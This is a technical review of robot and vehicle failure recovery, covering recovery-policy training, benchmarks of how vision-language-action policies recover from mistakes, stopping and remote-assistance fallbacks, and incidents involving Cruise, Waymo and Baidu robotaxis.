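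E[(sum over steps where the walking policy acted of ∇ log π(a | s)) × total reward of the run],

where π(a | s) is the probability that the walking policy chooses action a in state s, and ∇ is the rate of change with respect to θ. In practice, the update skips the recovery steps but still takes their consequences into account. The method also trains the walking policy to imitate recovery actions, but only those from recoveries that succeeded.

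| Robot | Falls in ordinary training | Falls with SafeExplorer | Reduction | Reduction after counting the recovery policy's own training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 255 times | 21 times |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 43 times | 2 times |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 21 times | 2.8 times |

The last column is the fairer figure for a robot that uses its recovery policy in only one training project. The benefit grows if engineers reuse the policy for other tasks. On Ant, the walking policy fell about 90 times in the final evaluation without its recovery policy, while one trained in the ordinary way fell 939 times. Imitating successful recoveries seems to have taught the walking policy to avoid falls, even though its recovery policy was unreliable.

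### When the simulator is wrong

Recovery RL is the only system in this section with results from a physical robot. The others were trained and tested in simulation, and simulators are usually least accurate outside the envelope. Engineers check them mainly against data from normal operation because data from crashes and spins are expensive and dangerous to collect.

A small change to the one-dimensional example shows how much this can matter. The simulator assumes that the actuator always works at full strength, so that x' = x + u. Suppose that the real actuator works at full strength only up to x = 0.5, then weakens linearly, falling to 80 per cent at x = 0.9. The real system then follows x' = x + bu, where b = 1.25 − 0.5x for x above 0.5.

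Recovery is possible only if the hardest push makes x fall, which requires x < b. This limit is 1 in the simulator but about 0.83 in reality. From x = 0.9, a policy trained in the simulator can get back to 0.5 in 1.6 seconds there, but on the real system x would keep rising even under a full push. Recordings of normal operation below 0.5 can't reveal the error, however many there are, because the two systems behave identically in that range.

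Robertson and Manghwani propose that the recovery controller should monitor the built-in controller during normal flight and keep adjusting its own model. For example, if a quadcopter needs slightly more thrust to hover than the simulator predicts, the recovery controller could increase all its rotor speeds accordingly. This would detect an actuator that is 10 per cent too weak everywhere, but not one that weakens only beyond 0.5.

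A common precaution is to vary the simulator's physics from one training run to the next, so the policy can't rely on one exact value. In the example, a designer might train with many rates of actuator loss and count a state as recoverable only if the policy returns from it at every rate. This protects against the kinds and sizes of error the designer thought to include.

Researchers can also collect real data outside the envelope if failure is acceptable. They could throw a small quadrotor into the air several hundred times, as in the experiment described earlier, but they can't do this with an airliner.

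The recovery controller can also check the simulator's predictions as it runs. At x = 0.9 under a full push, the simulator predicts that x will fall at 0.1 per second, but in the real system x rises at 0.1 per second. With accurate sensors, the controller could detect the error within a few readings. Even if the full push continues, x will pass its limit of 2 after about 1.9 seconds, so any other response has to begin before then.

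## How well general-purpose robot policies recover

The recovery policies described so far aim for a fixed state, such as level flight for an aircraft or an upright stance for a walking robot. A general-purpose robot arm rarely has a single state that counts as recovered. A vision-language-action (VLA) policy often controls the arm, using camera images and an instruction such as "place the cup on the mat". If the robot drops the cup, returning the arm to a standard pose doesn't recover the cup. The right next movement depends on where the cup landed, whether it is upright, and how much of the task remains complete. No sensor measures lost progress, so the policy has to infer it from the images.

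A robot arm usually has more time to recover than an aircraft, because a dropped cup tends to stay where it lands. But vision-language-action (VLA) policies are prone to compounding error, because they learn mostly from successful demonstrations.

*Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) measured how often policies running on SO-101, a low-cost robot arm, corrected their own mistakes without help. The best, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, recovered in 30.77 per cent of its opportunities, while SmolVLA recovered in 3.23 per cent. These rates are rough because the counts are small (another policy, ACT, recovered twice in 31 opportunities). They are also hard to compare because each policy had to recover from its own mistakes, and some may have been worse than others.

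### Starting every policy from the same mistake

*RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by giving every policy the same mistakes to recover from. Its benchmark has 2,000 scenarios, half in LIBERO and half in RoboTwin, two collections of simulated manipulation tasks. On each platform, 800 scenarios are for developing recovery methods and 200 are for testing.

Each test works as follows:

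1. Reset the task to its normal start.
2. Replay a recorded list of actions, up to the point where the run has gone wrong.
3. Give control to the policy under test, with the original instruction.
4. Count a success if the policy completes the original task within the usual number of steps, not counting the replayed ones.

Replaying a recording brings the robot to each state through physical interaction, so nobody has to place objects by hand in the simulator. After a replay, the gripper and the objects must be within 2 millimetres of their recorded positions. However, the policy starts with a fresh history, while the history of a policy in use would include its own mistake.

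All the RoboTwin scenarios come from failed runs of four policies. Policies on LIBERO fail too rarely to supply enough cases, so only 42 of its 200 test scenarios arose naturally. Li and colleagues made another 127 by adding random noise to the arm's movements during the first 150 steps. A human operator created the other 31 and then completed the task to prove that recovery was possible.

### Normal success and recovery

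Li and colleagues tested six policies on each platform. On LIBERO, the UnifoLM policy from robot maker Unitree did best from a normal start but failed in more than half of the recovery scenarios.

| Policy on LIBERO | Success from a normal start | Success in recovery |
|---|---|---|
| UnifoLM | 98.83% | 48.00% |
| Cosmos-Policy | 97.83% | 52.10% |
| Fast-WAM | 96.83% | 54.00% |
| π0.5 | 94.17% | 64.40% |
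| Being-H0.5 | 91.67% | 46.80% |
| π0 | 85.17% | 37.80% |

The gap in recovery between π0.5 and UnifoLM is 16.4 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 9.1 to 23.8, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Li and colleagues suggest that π0.5 may benefit from more varied training data and from predicting subtasks explicitly. The two policies differ in many other ways, so this explanation is only a guess.

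Tests with unfamiliar lighting, camera angles or layouts don't predict recovery well either. On LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that changes such conditions before the run begins, Cosmos-Policy scores 82.2 per cent and Fast-WAM only 51.5 per cent. But Fast-WAM is slightly better at recovering when something goes wrong during a run.

Recovery also depends on the stage of the task. On RoboTwin, the policy LingBot-VA recovered in 86 per cent of scenarios where the gripper was badly positioned while approaching an object. It recovered in only 22 per cent of those where the gripper was badly positioned while placing the object, compared with 65 per cent for Fast-WAM. To correct an approach, the robot mostly has to find the object again, whereas correcting a placement involves adjusting something it may already be holding.

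### Policies are worst at their own mistakes

Li and colleagues knew which policy's failure produced each RoboTwin scenario, so they could test policies on their own failures. The policies recovered in 15 to 20 per cent of these scenarios, while the best alternative policy for each group of scenarios recovered in 58 to 70 per cent.

Those alternatives are the best of five in each group, chosen after the results were known. The average alternative recovered in 45 to 56 per cent of cases, which is still a large difference. The last column of the table below is derived from the published results for each group.

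| Policy on RoboTwin | Normal start | All recovery scenarios | Its own failures | Other policies' failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 83.8% | 59.5% | none included | 59.5% |
| Fast-WAM | 81.0% | 49.3% | none included | 49.3% |
| LingBot-VLA | 64.3% | 43.2% | 19.8% | 48.5% |
| X-VLA | 54.3% | 49.8% | 17.8% | 54.2% |
| SmolVLA | 42.7% | 33.0% | 17.3% | 44.2% |
| π0.5 | 34.5% | 32.6% | 15.2% | 39.4% |

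X-VLA, SmolVLA and π0.5 do about as well when they start from states where other policies failed as they do from a normal start, or slightly better. Their overall recovery scores are lower because they do worse from their own failures. The comparison isn't exact, because leaving out a policy's own failures also leaves out some of the tasks that are hardest for it. Still, the result means that the overall ranking depends partly on whose failures are in the test, which helps LingBot-VA and Fast-WAM because none of the failures are theirs.

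### How the selection of scenarios affects the scores

The low scores on a policy's own failures result partly from how Li and colleagues chose the scenarios. Three annotators looked for the point where each failed run went permanently wrong. They discarded a point if the policy later recovered, so the benchmark includes few mistakes that a policy could correct by itself.

Li and colleagues then gave four policies five attempts each at every candidate scenario, and kept those with between 2 and 18 successes out of 20. This removed states that were almost hopeless or almost trivial. π0.5's score of 64.40 per cent could therefore be higher or lower than its probability of recovering from a typical mistake, depending on how common each kind of excluded state is.

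The filter also guarantees that at least one of the four policies can sometimes recover. If the policy that caused a failure fails all five attempts, the other three must succeed in at least two of their 15 attempts, or 13 per cent. The average alternative did far better than that, so the filter alone can't explain the gap in success rate between a policy and its alternatives.

Recovery would reach 95.63 per cent on RoboTwin and 91.80 per cent on LIBERO if an operator could always pick the right policy for each scenario. But these figures reward luck, because the best policy was picked after the results were known. Six identical policies that each succeeded half the time would score about 77 per cent by this measure if each made five attempts. A more useful comparison is a human operator who took over from the point of failure and succeeded in 82 per cent of 50 LIBERO scenarios.

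### Going back to an earlier state

Li and colleagues tried two remedies, reversion and correction, with π0.5 on LIBERO. Reversion starts the policy 30 steps before the point of failure. Correction lets a second controller act for 30 steps and then returns control to π0.5. They trained this controller on other policies' successful recoveries from scenarios where π0.5 usually failed. They also tested both remedies with a monitor that decides when to apply them.

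| Method | Recovery on LIBERO |
|---|---|
| π0.5 without help | 64.4% |
| Reversion at the point of failure | 74.0% |
| Reversion when the monitor raises an alarm | 77.0% |
| Correction at the point of failure | 71.2% |
| Correction when the monitor raises an alarm | 75.5% |

Both remedies help, but the monitor's benefit is less certain because its gains are only 3 to 4 points and have no confidence intervals. With X-VLA on RoboTwin, reversion alone raised recovery from 49.8 to 54.5 per cent, and adding a monitor raised it to 59.0.

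Reversion is easy only in a simulator, which can rewind the objects as well as the robot. A real arm can retrace its path, but a cup it has dropped stays on the floor. The 74.0 per cent figure is therefore an optimistic estimate for physical backtracking. Rewinding further would presumably help more, since π0.5 succeeds 94 per cent of the time from the normal start of these tasks.

Rewinding helped less in another test. In *CARE*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) returned a simulated robot to the end of the last completed stage whenever a monitor detected an error. Average success on three tasks rose from 39.7 to 45.7 per cent. The policy may make the same mistake again, because rewinding doesn't change the policy.

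### Making the situation look familiar

If the objects can't go back, a system can sometimes make the new situation look like an old one to the policy. Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming the Unseen*, do this for objects that someone moves during a task. Their policy is not a VLA policy and learns each task separately. It comes with a world model, a network that predicts what the robot will observe after a given series of actions. The recovery works as follows:

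1. Compare the world model's prediction with the real observation. A large difference suggests that something has moved.
2. Wait for the object to come to rest, and use a separate tracking system to measure how far it has moved.
3. Move the arm by the same distance.
4. Let the policy continue from predicted observations, as though the object were still in its expected place.
5. When that part of the task is finished, move the arm back by the same distance and return to real observations.

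On ten simulated tasks, this succeeded 73.8 per cent of the time, while a similar policy with the same tracking system but no predictions succeeded 23.9 per cent of the time. On a real arm, it succeeded in 25 of 30 runs, compared with 1 of 30 for the policy without predictions. Tracking the object is evidently not enough if the object still appears in a place unfamiliar to the policy.

The real tasks may have suited the method unusually well. Without disturbances, the robot completed 77 per cent of runs using only predictions after its first observations. This suggests that the tasks mostly required a fixed movement from the right starting point. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the method struggles with slipping grippers and several disturbances in a row. Tracking errors can build up over a long task.

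*Back to the Familiar Future* (2026) applies a similar idea to VLA policies that predict future images. Before the task begins, the policy generates images of how the task should progress. After a disturbance, a selector picks one as the goal, so the policy doesn't have to predict a new future from an unfamiliar scene. On LIBERO with artificial failures, this raised the success rate from 56.3 to 74.0 per cent. The experimenters timed the recovery to match each failure, so a real monitor's delays and false alarms would probably reduce the gain.

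### Choosing the right repair

A robot with several ways to recover can choose between them by finding the cause of the problem. In *InFeR*, Wang, Loo and Hsu (2025) tested this approach on Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, with policies that navigate from camera images. When their method detects an unfamiliar view, it calculates which part of the image contributed most to the detection. If the cause is on the right, the robot turns left, and vice versa. Otherwise it backtracks by carrying out its recent actions in reverse. After too many failed attempts, it stops and asks for help.

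Backtracking is more practical for a walking robot than for an arm, because a robot that has walked into a corner usually hasn't changed its surroundings on the way. But reversing its actions doesn't help if someone has since stepped into the path behind it.

Wang and colleagues compared this with a version that detected the same problems but chose its response at random. When a moving obstacle appeared at close range, the informed robot handled it in 8 of 10 trials and the random one in 5. When clutter trapped the robot but left a way out nearby, the informed robot succeeded 8 times and the random one 7, but the informed robot was faster, averaging 6.7 seconds against 10.4. With samples this small, two methods that each succeed 65 per cent of the time would produce a gap of three or more in favour of the informed one about one time in eight.

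A robot can also choose by predicting what each repair would achieve. In *ForkCast* (2026), Wen, Zeng and colleagues use a world model to compare three options for a VLA policy:

- continue as planned
- move the camera for a better view and ask the policy for a new plan
- move the gripper to the object's current position and grasp it again

A second network estimates how far each option would advance the task, and the robot carries out the best one. On five simulated tasks in which an object slipped or something hid it from view, success rose from 13.3 to 30.0 per cent. The best fixed repair strategy reached 21.7 per cent, so choosing between options added about 8 points. The robot still failed 70 per cent of the time, and it has to move its camera before every decision, even when it then continues as planned.

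*ReCoVLA* (2026) trains a separate corrective policy for each known type of failure and uses a vision-language model to identify the type. If the model doesn't identify it, the original policy continues uncorrected. This avoids applying the wrong correction, but the robot gets no help with new types of failure.

### Consulting a remote model

Some decisions may need broader reasoning than a robot's own computer can provide. *Selective Agentic Recovery for UAV Autonomy with a Persistent Mission Runtime* (Park, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that can consult a remote language model when it gets stuck, for example at a dead end. The drone's own software continues to fly it. A small learned model, called a gate, determines when a consultation is worth the delay and cost. The language model can only choose from a list of recovery skills, such as realigning with the goal or holding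 position, and the drone checks the choice before acting on it.

Five versions flew the same 40 hard missions in simulation. They had to finish each mission within 1 metre of the goal, without a collision or a failed connection to the remote model.

| When the drone consults the remote model | Successes in 40 hard missions | Average consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2 | 0 |
| Once | 30 | 1.0 |
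| At regular intervals | 25 | 3.0 |
| When a hand-written rule says so | 39 | 1.2 |
| When the learned gate says so | 38 | 1.0 |

Consulting the model more often did not help, partly because each call can fail. The version that consulted it regularly had nine connection failures in the hard missions. The hand-written rule worked as well as the learned gate on those missions, but on easy routes it averaged 1.2 calls per mission, compared with 0.15 for the gate. In ten trials with a small physical drone facing a blocked path, the gated version succeeded every time and the version without consultation never did.

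These results show that a stuck drone benefits from some outside intervention, but not that the intervention has to come from a language model. Park and colleagues didn't test a version that chose a recovery skill by a simple local rule, which might have done as well with so few skills to choose from.

### Recovery data or a recovery mechanism

To help a VLA policy recover better, engineers can train it on more recoveries, add a mechanism that detects errors and steers the response, or do both. Xiao and colleagues, whose own method combines the two, provide the most direct comparison.

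To create the training data, the researchers run the policy 100 times and measure its errors, such as how far the gripper is from the object when it closes. They fit a probability distribution to the errors at each stage of the task, then draw new errors from it and simulate their consequences. A motion planner demonstrates how to correct each error. On a real robot, a person gives the demonstrations by remote control. The demonstrations are short and end when the robot has, for example, regained its grip.

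GPT-4.1, a language model, first divides the task into stages and prepares corrective instructions for each. During the task, a monitor builds a three-dimensional model of the gripper, object and target from the camera images. It then sends the policy a command to continue, adjust its position or repeat the stage. The same policy carries out ordinary and corrective instructions, so no other controller takes over.

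Xiao and colleagues tested each part separately on five simulated tasks with two VLA policies. When they left out the corrective demonstrations, they used the same number of ordinary ones instead.

| Training and execution | Success with π0 | Success with π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | 31.6% | 11.8% |
| Mechanism only | 35.8% | 13.8% |
| Corrective data only | 40.8% | 20.8% |
| Both | 54.8% | 31.6% |

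The data alone helped more than the mechanism alone, by 5 to 7 points. Adding the mechanism to the data raised success by another 14.0 and 10.8 points. A plausible explanation is that a policy needs examples of grasping an object again before it can follow an instruction to do so, and may still need the instruction to do it at the right time. Much of the combined effect with π0 came from one task, lifting a pot, where success rose from 62 to 91 per cent. Without that task, the mechanism still added about 10 points beyond the data alone.

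The choice of training errors mattered too. In a test on a partly different set of tasks, π0 averaged a 56.6 per cent success rate when trained on errors drawn from the policy's own failures, compared with 44.4 per cent when trained on the same number of errors spread evenly over the same range. This fits the finding that policies recover worst from their own mistakes, and the reasoning behind DAgger, which also collects corrections in the states a learner's errors lead to.

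The complete method also raised π0's success rate on a real two-armed robot from 30.8 to 50.0 per cent, across four tasks with 100 trials each. FailSafe, an earlier recovery method, reached 36.3 per cent. Only the team that designed the method has measured the separate effects of data and mechanism on success, and only in simulation.

The other studies can't settle the question. Li and colleagues put their borrowed corrections into a separate controller but didn't report training π0.5 itself on the same recoveries, which might have worked just as well. Many mechanisms also need their own recovery data, so the distinction isn't clear-cut. Wen and colleagues, for instance, trained their world model on recorded outcomes of each repair.

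For now, there is better evidence for starting with corrective data, especially data from the policy's own failures. A mechanism is worth adding once the policy has learned the corrections that the mechanism will prompt. Even the combination does poorly on harder failures. Xiao and colleagues built a second benchmark, FSR-Bench, with 36 types of failure divided into easy and hard. Every policy in it trained on corrective data, so the comparison isolates the mechanism's effect. For easy failures, such as a missed grasp, adding the mechanism raised π0's recovery rate from 38.8 to 57.2 per cent. For hard ones, such as a tipped object or an already occupied target, the rate rose only from 15.8 to 21.2 per cent.

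## Stopping, or calling a person, as the fallback

Any recovery controller will sometimes meet a state that it can't identify or can't bring the system back from. The system must then either stop or ask a person for help. Whether each option is safe depends on where the system is, what surrounds it, and whether someone is free to answer.

### Which systems can stop

Stopping works as a fallback if the system can come to rest in the time and space it has, stay at rest, and do no harm while it waits. A robot arm with brakes on its joints usually meets all three conditions. A car can nearly always come to rest, but waiting in a motorway lane is dangerous. An aeroplane can't stop in the air because its wings need airspeed, so its nearest equivalent is a landing. If the pilot can't land, Garmin's Autoland, available on some light aircraft since 2020, chooses an airport and lands there, which takes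 many minutes of accurate flying.

Switching off the controller does not necessarily stop the system. In the one-dimensional system x' = x + u, cutting the power at x = 0.1 sets u to zero, so x doubles about every 0.7 seconds and passes the limit of 2 after about 3 seconds. The system can rest at zero only while a working controller keeps correcting it.

A walking robot in mid-step has a similar problem. Engineers often model it as an upside-down pendulum that pivots on the foot. If x is the horizontal distance from the foot to the robot's centre of mass, h the height of that centre and g the acceleration due to gravity, then

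x'' = (g/h) × x.

It follows that v² − (g/h)x² stays constant during a step, where v is the robot's speed. The robot can come to rest balanced over its foot only if this quantity is zero, so it has to place the foot a distance v√(h/g) ahead of its centre of mass. If the centre of mass is 0.9 metres high and the robot is moving at 1 metre per second, that distance is 30 centimetres. At 2 metres per second it is 61 centimetres, which may be further than the leg can reach. The robot then needs several more steps to stop, and it falls if its motors lock in mid-stride.

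### Spacecraft safe mode

Spacecraft have the most developed version of stopping and waiting. When the onboard software detects a fault it can't resolve, the spacecraft enters safe mode. It shuts down instruments and other nonessential equipment, turns any solar panels toward the Sun, keeps its temperature within limits, points an antenna at Earth and waits for instructions.

NASA's New Horizons probe entered safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before it flew past Pluto, because its main computer had too many tasks at once. Radio signals took about four and a half hours each way, but engineers diagnosed the fault and had the probe ready for its science observations by 7 July.

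Waiting is low-risk in space because there is normally nothing nearby to hit and the spacecraft's path is predictable for weeks. But a spacecraft that waits during a short, unrepeatable event can miss it. For the Pluto flyby, the New Horizons team changed the fault response so that the probe would try to fix a problem and carry on with its schedule, because it would have missed Pluto if it had waited for Earth. Engineers make similar changes before a spacecraft fires its engine to enter orbit.

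Safe mode also relies on people on the ground to diagnose the fault correctly. In 1998, after the SOHO solar observatory entered its emergency mode, controllers misread the fault and switched off a working gyroscope, nearly losing the spacecraft.

### The minimal risk condition

In automated driving, the equivalent of safe mode is the minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the vehicle can't or shouldn't continue its trip. The term comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), commonly known as J3016. The process of reaching this condition is called the fallback.

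J3016 sorts driving systems into levels partly by who is responsible for the fallback. A Level 3 system drives by itself in some conditions but needs a person who is ready to take over. According to Connected Automated Driving, a European site that reproduces the standard's definitions, such a system may be able to stop itself on an empty hard shoulder but not where there is no shoulder. A Level 4 system has to reach the minimal risk condition without a person.

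Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that a "minimal risk condition" as J3016 defines it need not have minimal risk, and that J3016 disclaims any role as a safety standard. Where and how to stop depends on the vehicle and the fault. The British standards body BSI gives two examples in *Minimal risk condition*. A car on a motorway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder and brake gently, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) might halt immediately. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024) sets requirements and tests for the two simplest manoeuvres, a straight stop and a stop within the lane.

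UN Regulation 157 has applied since 2021 to cars that keep their lane automatically on motorways, at first up to 60 kilometres per hour and since 2023 up to 130. When the system can't continue, it tells the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car puts on its hazard lights and slows down in its lane, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. The car must wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting this manoeuvre, unless there is a severe failure.

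At 130 kilometres per hour, a car that keeps its speed for those ten seconds covers 361 metres, then another 163 while braking. The system therefore has to drive competently for about 19 seconds and half a kilometre after detecting that it can't continue. This is feasible when the car is nearing its motorway exit, but much harder when the system can no longer detect the road.

The newer UN rules cover automated driving in general. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle forum adopted Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and a matching UN Regulation, No. 185, on 24 June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the proposal for No. 26, which requires manufacturers to run a safety management system, test the vehicle virtually, on tracks and on roads, report on it after it goes into service, and write a safety case, a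 documented argument that the system can perform the whole driving task safely. A manufacturer would have to defend its choice of fallback in that argument.

Neither regulation had made much difference on the road by late 2026. Governments have six months from the UN's notification to object to a new UN Regulation, so Regulation No. 185 couldn't take effect before the last days of the year. It then applies only in countries that accept it, according to a United Nations (2026) notice. The Global Technical Regulation takes effect through national law, and Bennett Jones expects Canada, for example, to update its standards over the coming years.

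### How long a driver needs

Many drivers can take the wheel within ten seconds, but some need longer. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control when there was no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. They were slower when they had been reading a newspaper.

In *Take over!* (2013), Gold and colleagues compared five and seven seconds of warning before drivers had to take control, and found that drivers with the shorter warning decided faster but generally worse. Drivers also need time to steady their steering after they take the wheel, which Merat and colleagues put at about 35 to 40 seconds in *Transition to manual* (2014).

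These times are long compared with the time available in a fast failure. In the one-dimensional example, a rescue from x = 0.6 has to begin within 1.6 seconds, less time than the fastest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator needed. A request for help is useful only if it comes while the policy can still control the system, for instance when a map shows that the road ahead is unsuitable.

Handovers also tend to come at difficult moments, because automation drives the easy stretches and disengages on the hard ones. The driver then faces an unusual situation without having followed how it developed, and with less recent practice than someone who drives all the time. The crew of Air France 447 faced this kind of handover when their autopilot disconnected.

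### The Cruise collision

Driverless taxis have no driver to hand over to, so their software has to choose the fallback. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise. Koopman uses the investigation that Cruise commissioned to reconstruct what happened next.

| Seconds from the car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
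| −0.78 | The pedestrian enters the car's lane; immediate braking would have avoided her |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop, with her underneath |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
| within 5 | Remote staff connect and see that it is already moving |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a slowdown |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |

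The car's software had detected a collision. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), it chose between pulling over and staying put based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. It classified this collision as a side impact and chose to pull over, partly because the car's own body hid the area near the bumper from its lidar.

Pulling over is sensible after a scrape with another car, because a vehicle standing in traffic can cause a second crash. But any movement is dangerous when a person is underneath the car. The manoeuvre also couldn't have achieved its purpose here. In its statement on the investigation's findings, Cruise says the car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map kept it from recognising this.

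The software never detected that someone was trapped, although a side camera showed her legs throughout. A much cruder check limited the harm. Her body resisted the car's motion, a front wheel spun, and the mismatch between commanded and actual movement triggered a degraded mode that stopped the car. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and said that with the update, the car would have stayed where it was. The update corrects this kind of misclassification, but Koopman argues more broadly that after a collision, the car shouldn't move until the system knows where every nearby pedestrian is, including anyone under the vehicle, and that a short wait for remote staff is worth blocking the lane. The staff connected about three seconds after the car first stopped, so even a short wait might have prevented the dragging. Koopman suggests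 that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have led the designers to prioritize clearing the road quickly.

### The San Francisco power cut

Two years later, cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, caused harm in the same city by standing still. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco, including traffic lights. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

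During the blackout, some Waymo cars stopped and asked remote staff to confirm that they could go. The Voice of San Francisco reports testimony from a Waymo director that the cars coped at first, but that requests built up as the blackout continued into the evening. The staff fell behind, and cars waited in the road.

A single car that waits for confirmation at a dark junction loses a few seconds and may avoid a crash, but when a whole fleet does this at once, the waits grow and the cars block traffic. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, at least three Waymo vehicles obstructed emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others got in the way of firefighters, including some on their way to the substation. Crews had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times.

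SFCTA also reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which is probably a count of stops rather than individual cars. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) says Waymo has only about 1,000 cars in the city, and GSMinfo's *Погасли светофоры — и роботакси замерли*, which summarises an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more.

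The telephone line for emergency services failed under the same load. City dispatchers called it 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one waited 53 minutes. Waymo eventually paused its service and told the cars to park. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and no sign of a software failure in the cars. That seems right, since each car did roughly what its designers intended. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

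### Why remote staff run out

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on answers from seven companies in early 2026, describes remote assistants who mostly answer questions and approve or suggest actions while the car's own software keeps driving. Tesla is an exception because its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph.

The report criticises the delay on these connections, which averaged 100 to 300 milliseconds one way at the companies that gave figures. A car at 30 mph travels 3.4 metres in a quarter of a second, so the delay matters a lot for remote driving. It matters far less for a stopped car that needs permission to go, where waiting for a person to become free is the larger problem.

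Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty for some 3,000 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). None of the seven companies would disclose how often its cars need help, so the following figures are only an illustration. If each car needs help once an hour and each request takes an assistant 30 seconds, about 25 assistants are busy at any moment, so 70 looks like more than enough.

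Now suppose that a blackout affects 1,000 cars and all 70 assistants serve only them. Together they can answer 140 requests a minute.

| Driving time between requests | Length of each stop | Cars standing still at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 0.5 minutes | 8 |
| 10 minutes | 0.5 minutes | 48 |
| 5 minutes | 2.1 minutes | 300 |
| 2 minutes | 5.1 minutes | 720 |

In the last row, 140 cars set off each minute and each drives for two minutes before it stops again, so only 280 are moving. The queue is very short until each car requests help more often than about every 6.6 minutes, and beyond that point the number of stopped cars climbs quickly. In real traffic it would climb even faster, because stopped cars block junctions, which leads to more requests.

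To clear the queue in the last row, the company would need either 200 assistants or cars that ask less than a third as often. Waymo has done some of both. It says it has improved its staffing for major incidents, and it now sends the cars information about regional outages so that they can cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out. But fewer checks mean fewer chances to catch a mistake, and without data on how often assistants refuse permission, outsiders can't tell how much the change reduces safety.

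A human assistant can also be wrong. US accident investigators found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an assistant gave the car incorrect information, although every company told the senator's office that its cars would reject dangerous advice.

### Similar failures in 2026

On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis belonging to the Chinese company Baidu stopped in traffic in Wuhan. Some passengers were afraid to get out because their cars were in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with vehicles passing on both sides, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites local reports that some people stayed inside for nearly two hours.

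The police reported no injuries and blamed a system failure. iFeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese technology column, claims that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud service, which triggered a minimal-risk response of stopping on the spot. It also says that other drivers rear-ended some of them. Baidu hadn't published the cause by September, when FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that the service had resumed in some outlying districts.

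If iFeng's account is correct, the cars could still sense their surroundings and steer, but one lost connection made all of them stop wherever they were. According to iFeng, a draft of a mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June, requires the onboard system to respond reasonably by itself when communication is unreliable or remote help fails.

California focused on how companies deal with the emergency services. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* summarises rules that require companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds. If officials declare an area off limits during an emergency, companies must also direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight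 and enforcement requirements*. These rules let someone deal with a stranded car sooner, but they don't prevent cars from getting stranded.

Waymo's trouble with floods shows how hard it is to tune a stopping rule. In May 2026, the company recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after one drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that on 18 November, Waymo cars sat in flooded San Francisco streets and blocked junctions. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) adds that Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, then paused the service at about 11 a.m. Withdrawing cars early, while they can still drive to a depot, avoids the choice between driving through water and stopping in it, but works only for hazards that someone can forecast.

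A week earlier, California had barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, partly because three of them had kept driving into a construction zone they should have stayed out of (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

### Fallbacks that outsiders trigger

A cautious fallback gives other people a way to stop the machine. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. They needed no technical skill, because the cars were designed to stop when something was clearly wrong. Someone could exploit the same behaviour to trap a passenger or block a road. Interfering with a shared service, such as the mobile network, could affect many vehicles at once.

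Making the monitor less sensitive doesn't solve the problem of attackers causing needless stops, because the monitor would then also miss real faults. An attacker may do more damage by suppressing a necessary stop than by causing a needless one.

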